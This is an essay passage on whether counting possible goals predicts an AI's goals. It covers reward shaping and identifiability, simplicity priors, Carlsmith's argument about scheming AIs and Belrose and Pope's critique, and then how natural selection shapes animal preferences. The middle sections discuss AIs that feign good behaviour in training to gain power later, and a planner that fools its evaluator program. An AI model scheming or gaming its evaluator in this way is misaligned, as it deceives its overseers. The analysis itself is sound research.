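Counting becomes harder when goals are numerical scores, because many different scoring functions can lead to the same choices. Suppose an agent maximises its expected score and gives three outcomes the scores 0, 1 and 3. It prefers a coin toss between the worst and the best, which averages 1.5, to the middle outcome for certain. If we double every score and add 7, the scores become 7, 9 and 13. The coin toss now averages 10 and the middle outcome scores 9, so the agent chooses as before. But if we take square roots of the original scores, the coin toss averages about 0.87 and the middle outcome scores 1, so the choice changes even though the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same. Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant never changes the agent's choices, so infinitely many scoring functions represent the same goal.

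Agents that act over many steps have another source of duplicates. In reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error, an agent receives a reward at each step and tries to collect as much as it can over time. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Designers often add small extra rewards to guide the agent, a practice called reward shaping, and would like to know when these extras change what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward never does. The designer picks any function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives each state a number, and replaces the reward R with

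R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step the agent waits.

A robot stands three steps from a door. It earns 10 points for reaching the door and loses 1 point for every step, with no discounting. Walking straight there earns 7 points. Going one step back first takes five steps in total and earns 5. If the potential is minus the distance to the door, each step closer earns an extra point and each step away loses one. The straight walk then earns 10 and the detour earns 8, so the straight walk is still better by 2. Both totals rise by the same 3 points because the potentials of the positions along the way cancel, leaving only the difference between start and finish.

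A careless bonus doesn't have this property. Suppose the designer gives the robot 3 points for each step towards the door and subtracts nothing for retreating. The robot then loses 2 points and gains 3 each time it steps back and forward again, so it would do best to pace up and down forever. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. It also shows that the only changes that are safe in every environment are adding a bonus that comes from a potential and multiplying the reward by a positive number.

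*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact test for whether two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a particular environment. The rankings match exactly when one function can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that keep the average reward of every action the same. For example, the last kind of change could replace rewards of 10 for heads and 0 for tails on a fair coin toss with a reward of 5 for either result. It can also give any reward to events that never happen in that environment, so two functions can count as the same goal in one environment and as different goals in another.

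This is why watching an agent may never reveal its reward function, even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, both fit the expert's behaviour equally well. If the agent in the world of twenty features can only ever reach 1,000 of the outcomes, its behaviour could distinguish at most 2<sup>1,000</sup> goals, about 10<sup>301</sup>, out of the original 10<sup>315,653</sup>.

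Duplicates also affect what it means for a goal to be "far from" an evolved one. Skalse and Abate show that measuring distance by comparing two functions score by score can mislead badly. Multiplying a function by a million moves it a long way without changing any preferences, while reversing the sign of every score reverses every preference but hardly moves the function if the scores are tiny. They therefore convert each function to a standard form, in which duplicates coincide, before measuring. A small distance then guarantees that an agent which optimised one function would do nearly as well as possible by the other. With a measure like this, someone could check how far a machine's reward function is from an animal's, for one environment at a time, but they would still need another way to decide how much weight each goal should get.

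### Weighting goals by the length of their descriptions

One popular way to weight goals favours those that are easy to state. If the shortest description of a goal takes ℓ bits, the goal gets weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI weights programs the same way.

In the world of twenty features, a goal that depends on all of them usually needs a list of more than a million marks, so its weight is practically nothing. A goal that uses only five features is much cheaper. There are 15,504 ways to choose five features from twenty, so 14 bits are enough to name them, and another 32 bits mark the acceptable combinations. Every such goal has a 46-bit description in this code. Since they all weigh the same, the share that uses the five animal features is about 1 in 15,504. (It is only "about" because a goal that really depends on fewer features appears under several lists.)

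The restriction to exactly five features is also arbitrary. We could instead give each length of list, from one feature to twenty, the same total probability, and divide that probability equally among the lists of that length. The chance that a list contains only features from the five animal ones is then exactly 1 in 64. Most of this chance comes from very short lists, since a single-feature list has a one-in-four chance of containing an animal feature.

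| What gets equal weight | Share of animal goals, 20 features | Share of animal goals, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of outcomes | about 10<sup>−315,643</sup> | 1 in a number about 3.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> digits long |
| Every list of five features | about 1 in 15,504 | about 1 in 75 million |
| Every length of list, then every list of that length | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,920 |

The share is small in every row, but a chance of 1 in 64 is about the same as that of tossing six heads in a row, while a chance of 10<sup>−315,643</sup> is effectively zero. The table also counts only goals made up entirely of animal features. Of the 15,504 lists of five features, 3,003 contain no animal feature, and the other four-fifths or so contain at least one, nearly always mixed with non-animal features. Whether these mixed goals are far from evolved ones depends on how "far" is defined.

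Description length also depends on the language. If a language has a one-bit word for "the five things animals want" and every other list needs 15 bits, the animal list's share among lists of five features rises from 1 in 15,504 to just over half. For general-purpose programming languages, this effect is limited. The shortest description in one language is never longer than the shortest description in another plus the length of a program that translates between them. But that program can be long, and here a saving of 14 bits is enough to cancel the rarity of the animal list.

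The claim that simple goals are more likely is of little use until we know which language the learner uses to describe them. Belrose and Pope (2024) make a similar complaint in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that if the language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and our intuitions about which goals sound simple don't help. What counts as simple would then depend on what the learning method makes easy to represent. For a system trained on human writing, this could well include hunger and friendship.

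### The counting argument

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines a more careful use of counting in his report *Scheming AIs*. He defines a *schemer* as an AI that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Developers usually train large AI systems with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which improves a network's score in many small steps. The counting argument is about which high-scoring network SGD will produce.

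Suppose trainers reward an AI for collecting gold coins in each training session, or episode. The AI could score well because it wants gold coins in that episode, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer could instead want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to behave well now. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

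This version counts only the goals that remain after selection by reward, rather than treating training as a random draw from all possible goals. Its division between schemers and non-schemers also differs from the division between evolved and alien goals. A schemer might have an evolved goal, such as status, and an AI that wants only gold coins is not a schemer, even though its goal is about as far from an animal's as a paperclip maximiser's is.

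Carlsmith calls the direct step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the *strict counting argument*, and he doubts it. The argument works only if SGD is about equally likely to produce any individual network that scores well, and he sees no good reason to assume this. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner. If the city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may hardly matter. If we don't know which he prefers, we may be inclined to divide our guesses among the cuisines instead of among the restaurants.

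Training may be able to overcome even a very lopsided count. In a hypothetical example from Carlsmith, there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities, a hundred extra steps are enough to overcome this ratio. The same reasoning applies to much larger ratios. In the world of twenty features, about one goal in 10<sup>315,643</sup> was an animal goal, and it would take 1,048,544 halvings to reach the animal goals. Carlsmith reports, from an informal conversation, that training a model with over a trillion parameters might well involve more than a million updates.

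This doesn't mean that training will find the right goals. Halving the set of possible goals helps only if the goals we want are in the half that remains. A successful schemer scores as well as an honest system, so separating them may require some difference other than the score. Carlsmith suggests that this difference might be the extra computation involved in scheming. He thinks it plausible that training would favor avoiding that computation even at a substantial disadvantage elsewhere.

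Carlsmith is influenced instead by what he calls the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. He gives weight to the number of ways but doesn't convert it into a probability. He gives much less weight to the idea that a model could behave well because it wanted its developers to get pay rises, partly because so few goals lead to it. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled.

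### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. They write that a network must have learned something fairly specific to succeed on new examples, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce one.

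One calculation counts the functions available to a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions that assign an answer to each pair, or about 1.10 × 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>. The network trained on only 992 sums, and about 2.75 × 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions get all of those right. The network learned to add even though the proportion of these functions that also get more than half of the remaining sums right was too small for the software to calculate.

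Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Goldstein's team found that these networks were close to the good ones that ordinary training reaches.

The parody refutes any argument that gives equal weight to every function that fits the training data, but it is less clear that any careful writer was relying on such an argument. Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope objected that a count should cover the ways to build a network, and that simple functions can be built in many more ways than complicated ones.

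To see why, suppose a memory has room for 100 bits and we fill it by tossing coins. The machine reads from the left and stops when it has a complete description. If a description takes 46 bits, the other 54 can be anything, so 2<sup>54</sup> fillings of the memory produce the same function. A description that takes 90 bits leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 fillings produce it. Counting every filling equally therefore gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. The rule for addition is short, while a table of a hundred million arbitrary answers would take about 179 megabytes. From this kind of count, we would expect the network to learn to add, which it did.

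But once goals are weighted by simplicity, it isn't obvious what counting them adds. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay compared the problem to estimating the bias of a coin after 600 heads and 400 tails. Almost every possible value is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another reader answered that the simplest goal would be something like maximising blackness, which nobody wants an AI to pursue. This is fair, but an AI with that goal would score well in training only if it was already scheming. If it wasn't, training would favour the simplest goal that earned the reward, which might be the intended goal or a close proxy for it. Finding out which of these happens requires experiments on trained networks.

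### Bertrand's chords

Belrose and Pope trace the problem to the *principle of indifference*, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They point out that this works for dice because manufacturers design them to land equally often on each face. A falling die could in principle come to rest at any angle, but it almost never ends up balanced on a corner. And if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of one half.

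The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic illustration in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. If you draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

We might choose the two ends of the chord at random. We can then turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

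We might instead choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. A side of the triangle at right angles to the radius crosses it halfway along. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

Or we might choose a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with the same center and half the radius. This smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

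Each calculation is correct, but each spreads its weight evenly over something different, as do the rows of the table above. The disagreement about the chord disappears once we specify a procedure for choosing it. If we spin a pointer twice to choose the ends, for example, the answer is 1/3. For AI systems, the procedure is the training and the choices of the people who run it, which a claim about "a random goal" leaves out.

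We can still reasonably assign probabilities under uncertainty. If one of a thousand townspeople committed a murder and we know nothing else, it would be odd to be confident that it was the baker. It is natural to count people in that case, but with goals, much of the disagreement is about what to count.

### Whether there is a goal to count

A proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer might rescue the counting argument. He proposes that we apply indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could spread our probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The parody about addition would then fail because it counts behaviours, but the argument about schemers could still hold.

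Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's principle and also attack the idea that goals are fundamental, which they call *goal realism*. On that view, an AI is an engine for achieving goals, with a separate goal slot like the one in some of Armstrong's designs. Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that a trained network has a large collection of habits that different situations trigger, and that what we call its goal is our summary of the resulting behaviour. They doubt that training would produce a separate slot, because an engine that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for the goal it has.

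Belrose and Pope add that even an objective written into a system may not describe what the system does. In their example, a language model suggests plans for a hospital operation, a second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system searches through a vast number of plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery. So a system can use a score to choose plans without forming a grand scheme to improve that score. The hospital would still be a bad one, and its behavior would resemble nothing that its designers or any animal ever wanted.

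Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what a frog is snapping at when it catches a fly. In a pond where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at dots gets as much food as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope agree with another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. They think evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations frogs are likely to meet.

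That may be right about frogs, but it doesn't settle much about how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. A frog in a tank with black pellets will either snap at them or not, and anyone who depends on the frog will care which, whether or not they call it the frog's goal. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which patterns in an AI's training data will guide it in unfamiliar situations. But their view makes the question easier to study, because it is about observable behaviour.

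Reductionism is also less convincing for agents that plan. A woman who buys a ticket to Leeds to see her sister has a picture of the visit in mind, and this picture explains the purchase. If she learned that her sister had moved to York, she would buy a ticket to York instead. An AI that planned in this way would have goals in much the same sense, even if no single part of it was a goal slot. We could then sensibly ask how many goals it could have had, though Huemer's principle would still not determine how to weight them.

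### Rare things that selection finds

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that proteins couldn't have evolved because a working one is extremely unlikely to form by chance. That argument fails because natural selection keeps proteins that work and modifies them, so it doesn't have to search through all the useless ones, however many there are. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so relatively few changes to the gene for one would produce a gene for the other.

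Gyges thinks Yudkowsky and his colleagues make the same mistake, and quotes their claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". According to Gyges, this makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two spaces. Gyges goes too far here, since someone could reach the same conclusion by arguing that training can't distinguish good goals from bad ones. But that argument would have to be about training, and the size of the space would add very little to it. Gyges accepts that the size of the space can help show that a strange mind is possible.

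In a reply to Belrose and Pope, one defender of counting argued that on every reasonable measure he could define, an AI ends up caring about something other than human values. The world of twenty features fits this pattern, since the animal goals had a small share in every row of the table. This is decent support for the size claim. It means that a process with no connection to animals or people would be unlikely to arrive at goals like theirs, so anyone who expects otherwise has the burden of naming the connection.

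The count doesn't show that a system's training is unconnected to its goals. The language with a special word for animal wants gave the animal list more than half of the weight. That language looks unreasonable only if we ignore how a language might get such a word. English has short words for food and family because people use them often. Similarly, a measure that reflects how a system learned will contain a lot of specific information about its training, and anyone who excludes such measures as unnatural has assumed that the training doesn't matter.

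Carlsmith's hazy argument survives the objections to indifference better than the strict one does. Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument for overfitting would be just as plausible, yet its conclusion is false. But worrying about overfitting was reasonable until people saw how large networks behave. We could dismiss the worry about scheming in the same way only if we knew that whatever steers training away from overfitting also steers it away from scheming. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith explicitly assumes that the AI pursues goals, that it understands its situation, that many goals would lead it to scheme, and that schemers would score close to the best possible in training. He then asks why, if all this is true, we would assume that training had produced something other than a schemer. This is a reason to look for evidence, but we can't use it to estimate how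 likely scheming is.

Nearly all possible DNA sequences would build no animal at all, let alone one with legs. Judging by a count of sequences alone, legs would seem extremely unlikely, but insects and vertebrates evolved them separately because walking helped their ancestors find food and escape predators. Goals like ours could be just as rare among possible goals and still appear regularly if something in the training of AI systems favoured them as strongly. The example doesn't show whether anything does, and selection also produced tapeworms, which are just as improbable among random sequences as horses.

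## Why natural selection produces a narrow range of goals

Desires can spread by natural selection, as physical traits do. Suppose some animals in a population inherit a slightly stronger liking for something. If the liking changes their behaviour in a way that affects how many young they leave, it becomes more or less common in the next generation. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) summarises about thirty years of economic models based on this process, in which individuals inherit preferences, preferences determine choices, and choices determine evolutionary success. Nearly all possible goals would fail at some step in this process.

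### What a goal has to survive

A goal can evolve only if genes can build it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds about 6.2 billion bits. A patternless goal in the world of twenty features is a list of about a million marks, which would fit easily. But each extra feature doubles the list. With 33 features it has about 8.6 billion marks, more than a human genome could store even if it encoded nothing else.

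Copying errors would ruin most of a genetic list that scored every possible outcome. A human child has several dozen new mutations, and selection removes a mutation only if it affects survival or reproduction. The scores for outcomes that no ancestor ever met would therefore change at random. Selection favors compact mechanisms that are used regularly, such as a taste receptor wired to the muscles for swallowing.

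This machinery has to accumulate in small steps, because an accident that rewires a large part of a brain nearly always does harm. Adjusting an existing taste is easy by comparison, as Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) point out in *Information, evolution and utility*. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others, selection can favour whichever amount of liking works best, however complicated the link between eating carrots and having healthy children. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would also have to evolve by trial and error, but in a vastly larger space of possible changes. Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary birds, which want a prime number of stones in the nest, would have a similar problem evolving. Their ancestors would have needed to tell thirteen stones from twelve or fourteen, and each half-finished version of the taste would have had to help them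 reproduce or hinder them very little.

A desire also needs a signal that the animal can detect. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) gives the example of a mate's immune system. The compatibility of the parents' immune systems affects their children's health, but nobody inherits knowledge of immune systems. Compatible mates do seem to smell good, so a liking for certain smells can lead people to choose them. If compatible mates had smelled, looked and sounded like everyone else, no preference for them could have evolved, however useful it would have been.

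Finally, the desire has to bring a return in descendants, or at least not lose too many. Suppose half of an asexual population has a taste for stacking pebbles, and the time this takes costs 1% of fitness, so that stackers leave 99 young for every 100 that the others leave. After n generations the ratio of stackers to others is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. Stackers make up 1% of the population when the ratio is 1 to 99, which happens when

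n = ln 99 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 457.

At 25 years per generation, this would take about 11,400 years, which is short compared with the lifetime of most species. A 10% reduction in fitness would have the same effect in 44 generations, and a 0.1% reduction in about 4,600. Sexual reproduction complicates the calculation because it reshuffles genes, but small reductions still add up over many generations.

### How concern for others gets in

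A gene can also spread when its bearer helps another animal that carries a copy of it. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition for this, now called *Hamilton's rule*:

r × b > c.

Here c is the number of young that the helper gives up, b is the number of extra young that the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

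Suppose a bird gives its brother food that would have let it raise one more chick of its own. If the brother can raise three more chicks with the food, r × b is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick the bird gave up, and the tendency to help spreads. If he can raise only 1.5 more on average, r × b is 0.75, and the tendency dies out. A cousin would have to gain more than eight chicks. For a stranger, r is zero, so no gain is large enough.

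A tendency to help strangers can still spread if they return the help, or if a reputation for generosity brings other rewards, because the helper then loses nothing overall. This favours concern for partners who reciprocate and resentment of those who don't. An impartial wish for the good of every creature could arise only as a side effect.

Hamilton's rule doesn't require an animal to calculate relatedness. If nestmates are usually siblings, a tendency to care for whoever shares the nest is enough. The same tendency can lead birds to feed a young cuckoo in their nest.

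### Why creatures don't simply want descendants

Samuelson and Swinkels show that a creature that fully understood how the world worked would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants. It would do strictly better than one that also valued eating and sex. Economists have proposed several reasons why real creatures want other things too, and all of these reasons depend on what a creature can find out.

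*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) begins with why a creature should have goals at all. It compares evolution to the owner of a firm, who pays by results, and the individual to a manager, who knows the day-to-day business. In its model, an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. If the best places stay the same for long enough, selection can produce an animal that automatically goes to them. If they change too quickly for that, an animal does better with an inherited taste for the right mixture of foods and the freedom to learn where they are. The taste was shaped by what happened to thousands of generations of the animal's ancestors.

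Robson and Robalino use a small example to explain why the taste should be for food and not for offspring. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that cares only about offspring tries each option once, then sticks with the one that produced more, choosing at random if they tie. It settles on B, the worse option, a third of the time, while an animal with an inborn preference for A always chooses the better one.

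The difference is large by evolutionary standards. A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3, so the experimenter averages 14/9, about 6.7% fewer than the animal that simply likes A. At that rate, experimenters would fall from half of an asexual population to 1% in about 67 generations, even if running the trials didn't further reduce their number of offspring. More trials would reduce the errors, but an animal that has two or three young in its life can't run many.

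*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) studies a similar problem in general form. In this *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, an individual must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payouts and can learn about them only by trying them. Robson considers individuals whose utility for each outcome reflects the rate at which it leads to expected offspring. He finds that they can adapt quickly to any pattern of payouts, and get the best evolutionary result, by following a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities. He also proves a converse, that any rule which achieves this for every pattern must implicitly have the same utility function. Having the function implicitly means only that the individual behaves as if it had it, so the proof doesn't establish what the individual feels or wants.

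In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal decides whether to accept or reject an option, such as a risky meal. It succeeds (by living long enough to breed, for example) with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It gets a noisy signal about each probability, and it has to turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, since no brain can have a perfect rule for every situation. It values success at 1, and selection may also give it a liking, y, for eating itself. It eats whenever y plus its estimate of p − q is above zero.

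They prove that the best value of y is zero only if eating and refusing are equally good, on average, when the animal judges them equal. In one of their examples, p varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the animal sees it exactly, while q is always 1/3 but the animal's signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the two estimates are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6. The best correction is a liking for eating worth 1/3 of a success, which raises the animal's success rate from 50% to about 52.5%. An animal that knew q would succeed about 55.6% of the time and would need no such liking.

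In this model, a liking makes up for a creature's mistakes, and its strength needn't match the value of the thing liked. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, because hardly anyone ever has good evidence that it would be wise to stop. They also show that the best liking can depend on which options are in view. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunt quite well but judge poorly whether he can safely skip a meal, because famines are rare and unpredictable. Selection could then favour making an uneaten steak in front of him painful, which would push him to eat it without pushing him to go on reckless hunts. On this view, being tormented by a bowl of cashews could be useful to a creature with limited information.

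Rayo and Robson reach a related result with a model in which selection has already adapted individuals to stable facts, such as the value of fatty food, while each individual observes local facts, such as where the prey is. Under certain assumptions about how actions and conditions combine, individuals make the best choices if their utility is fitness plus an amount that depends on the action. Such an individual would give up some expected offspring for more food.

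Both models therefore still include success or offspring among the things the creature values. They explain why selection adds a taste for food, but not why a general wish for descendants should be missing. Rayo and Robson note that the same choices could come from a utility function that leaves out offspring, since offspring depend on what the individual does and on conditions around it. The need for a signal probably explains more of why the wish is missing. An animal learns how many grandchildren it has, if at all, after it has made most of its choices. An animal without the idea of a descendant also couldn't want one, though it can respond to a small, noisy creature in its nest.

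The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term "vicarious selectors" for inner mechanisms that act as substitutes for natural selection. Heylighen's example is an animal that spits out a bitter berry. If animals ate every berry, poison would kill those that chose badly, but the bitter taste makes the animal reject the berry first. Heylighen infers that living things have values aimed at maximising fitness, but the example shows only that the animal avoids bitter tastes. It spits out a harmless berry if it is bitter and swallows a poisonous one if it is sweet.

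Selection also affects how creatures weigh the things they want. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) reviews work on attitudes to risk, impatience, status and relative consumption. Robson and Robalino describe a surprising result about risk, which can be shown with two large families of asexual creatures. Each parent has either one or three surviving young, with equal probability. In the first family, each parent's luck is separate, so the family doubles every generation and grows about 1,024-fold in ten. In the second, all parents in a generation have the same luck, so after five good generations and five bad ones the family has grown only 243-fold, although each parent faced the same odds as in the first. Selection can therefore favour a stronger dislike of risks that everyone shares than of risks that fall on individuals separately.

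### Preferences that cost almost nothing

Luck, as well as selection, can change how common a preference is. Some animals happen to leave more young than others, and their genes become more common whether or not those genes helped them reproduce. Biologists call this *genetic drift*, and it matters most in small populations.

In an asexual population of 1,000, a new gene with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading to everyone. A standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives a chance of about 1 in 1,100 for a gene that reduces fitness by 0.01%, and about 1 in 24 billion for one that reduces it by 1%. In a population of a million, even the 0.01% reduction lowers the chance to less than 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. Roughly, a harmful gene can spread by genetic drift if it reduces fitness by a fraction smaller than one divided by the size of the population.

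A species could therefore acquire preferences that do nothing for it, such as a slight liking for blue, as long as they hardly affect how the animal spends its time and food or how safe it is. Stacking pebbles might persist as an occasional habit, but not as an animal's main goal, because it would take far too much time and energy away from surviving and reproducing.

### Tails, and the females who like them

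Mate choice is harder to reconcile with the claim that selection leaves little room for arbitrary goals. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proposed that females could come to prefer an ornament that harmed the males who had it. *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) sets out his argument in two steps. If enough females prefer long tails, long-tailed males gain more through mating than they lose through early death, so long tails spread. Because choosy females mate with long-tailed males, their offspring tend to inherit the genes for both the tail and the preference. The preference then spreads along with the tail, although it does nothing for survival.

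Mark Kirkpatrick turned this into a simple genetic model in 1982, with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. Suppose the ornament lowers a male's chance of survival by 20%, and a choosy female is three times as likely to mate with a given ornamented male as with a given plain one. The ornament disappears if fewer than 12.5% of females are choosy, and spreads to every male if more than 30% are. Between these figures, the population settles at a mix of ornamented and plain males that depends on the proportion of choosy females. If 20% are choosy, for example, about 43% of newborn males carry the gene for the ornament. Nothing in the model favours one of these mixes over another.

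Russell Lande had published a different version the year before, in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (Lande 1981), in which many genes affect each trait and both traits can vary continuously. Lande assumes that males provide only genes and that females have many males to choose from. Lande and Arnold (1985) explain in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* that a female in this kind of model raises the same number of young whichever male she picks, so selection never acts directly on her preference. The preference changes only through drift or because its genes are inherited together with the genes for tails.

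In one version, each female prefers males whose tails exceed the current average by a certain amount. The population can then rest wherever

ȳ = α(z̄ − θ).

Here θ is the tail length that is best for survival, z̄ is the average length, and ȳ is the average excess that females prefer. The number α is larger when unusual tails are more dangerous or when females are less fussy. Suppose θ is 10 centimetres and α is 1/2. The average length can stay at 10 centimetres if females have no preference on average, at 12 if they prefer tails 1 centimetre longer than average, at 20 if they prefer tails 5 centimetres longer, or at 6 if they prefer tails 2 centimetres shorter. On a graph of preference against tail length, these points lie on a line called *Lande's line of equilibria*.

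The line can be stable or unstable. Suppose tails are 12 centimetres long and the preference is for an extra 2 centimetres, which is more than the 1 centimetre needed for balance. Tails get longer, and the preference rises with them. If the preference rises by a quarter of a centimetre for each extra centimetre of tail, the population settles at 16 centimetres with a preference for an extra 3. If it rises by three-quarters of a centimetre, which is more than α, the gap between the preference and its balancing value widens and both traits grow faster and faster, which is Fisher's *runaway*. The model has no upper limit, but a real population would eventually run out of suitable genes or of surviving males.

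The result can be arbitrary even without runaway. When the line is stable, populations can still drift along it, because no force returns them to where they started. In simulations by Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues, this drift could quickly produce new species, even in populations of 1,000 or more. The result also depends on the starting point. Veller and colleagues simulated Kirkpatrick's model for organisms with two copies of each gene, as most animals have. The ornament spread when 25% of the preference genes were initially of the choosy kind, but died out when only 15% were. Two populations in the same environment could therefore end up with different tastes.

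However, the models need a good deal of freedom to produce this. Veller and colleagues note that in most versions of the two-copy model, biologists don't find the stable lines typical of Kirkpatrick's simpler one. Runaway may also be uncommon. In the individual-based simulations of *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, the genetic values that arose under one type of preference never met Lande's condition for runaway.

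The assumption that choosing a mate does a female no harm matters most. A female who spends time comparing males may lose energy or meet a predator. Day (2000), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences*, explains that in the usual models any such harm, however small, eventually removes both the preference and the ornament. No selection acts on the preference along the line of equilibria, so even weak, steady selection against choosing returns it to zero. Day also describes two exceptions. If mutations tend to shorten tails, selection that restores the tails can maintain a preference. And if the best tail length differs from place to place, males who move between places keep local tails away from the local optimum. Females in some places will then prefer longer tails and females in others shorter ones, although the average preference across the whole range is zero.

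### A strange taste and a strange life

Populations along Lande's line differ in what females find attractive, but in all of them females want mates. The preference spreads because it guides mating and because the young inherit it together with the ornament. If females loved looking at long feathers but this didn't affect their choice of mates, the love of feathers would not become linked to the ornament and would not spread this way. The model therefore adds detail to the familiar goal of finding a mate but doesn't add a new goal.

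But the females' taste is part of the males' environment, so it can also shape what males want. Suppose females prefer males that build tall piles of pebbles. A male can want tall piles without knowing about this preference, and if wanting them for their own sake makes him build better ones, selection will favour that desire. He would then have a final goal about as odd as that of the birds with their prime-numbered nests. Something similar may happen when males compete with each other. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* describes a model in which the signals that males use to judge their rivals have a line of equilibria like Lande's.

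Unlike a paperclip maximiser, the pebble-builder has to stop building in order to eat, flee and mate, and his piles have to be where females can see them. If he cared only about pebbles, he would leave no young. Selection acts on all his wants together, so a strange want can survive if the combination produces enough descendants. The set of evolved goals is therefore considerably larger than the usual short list. It includes many goals that mix animal and non-animal features, but very few in which the non-animal features dominate.

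### What would hold on another planet

Some of these limits would apply wherever natural selection operated. Creatures would have to inherit their goals, or the means of acquiring them, and those goals, taken together, would have to let them reproduce about as well as their rivals. Large random changes would usually harm any complicated organism, so useful mechanisms would have to evolve mostly in small steps.

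The specific goals on the familiar list depend much more on how life works on Earth. Hunger suits animals that have to find and eat food, but a species that lived on sunlight might instead have a strong aversion to shade. A species that reproduced by splitting in two would have no mates to desire or choose between, and so no Fisherian runaway. Its members might also care about each other more than we do, perhaps valuing a sister's welfare as much as their own. Members of the same clone have a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's rule selection would favour helping whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost.

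Limited knowledge also seems to explain the absence of a plain wish for descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument implies that selection would favour such a wish in a creature that understood the consequences of its actions well enough. A creature that could observe the results of thousands of births would also have less trouble with small samples than an animal with two or three young.

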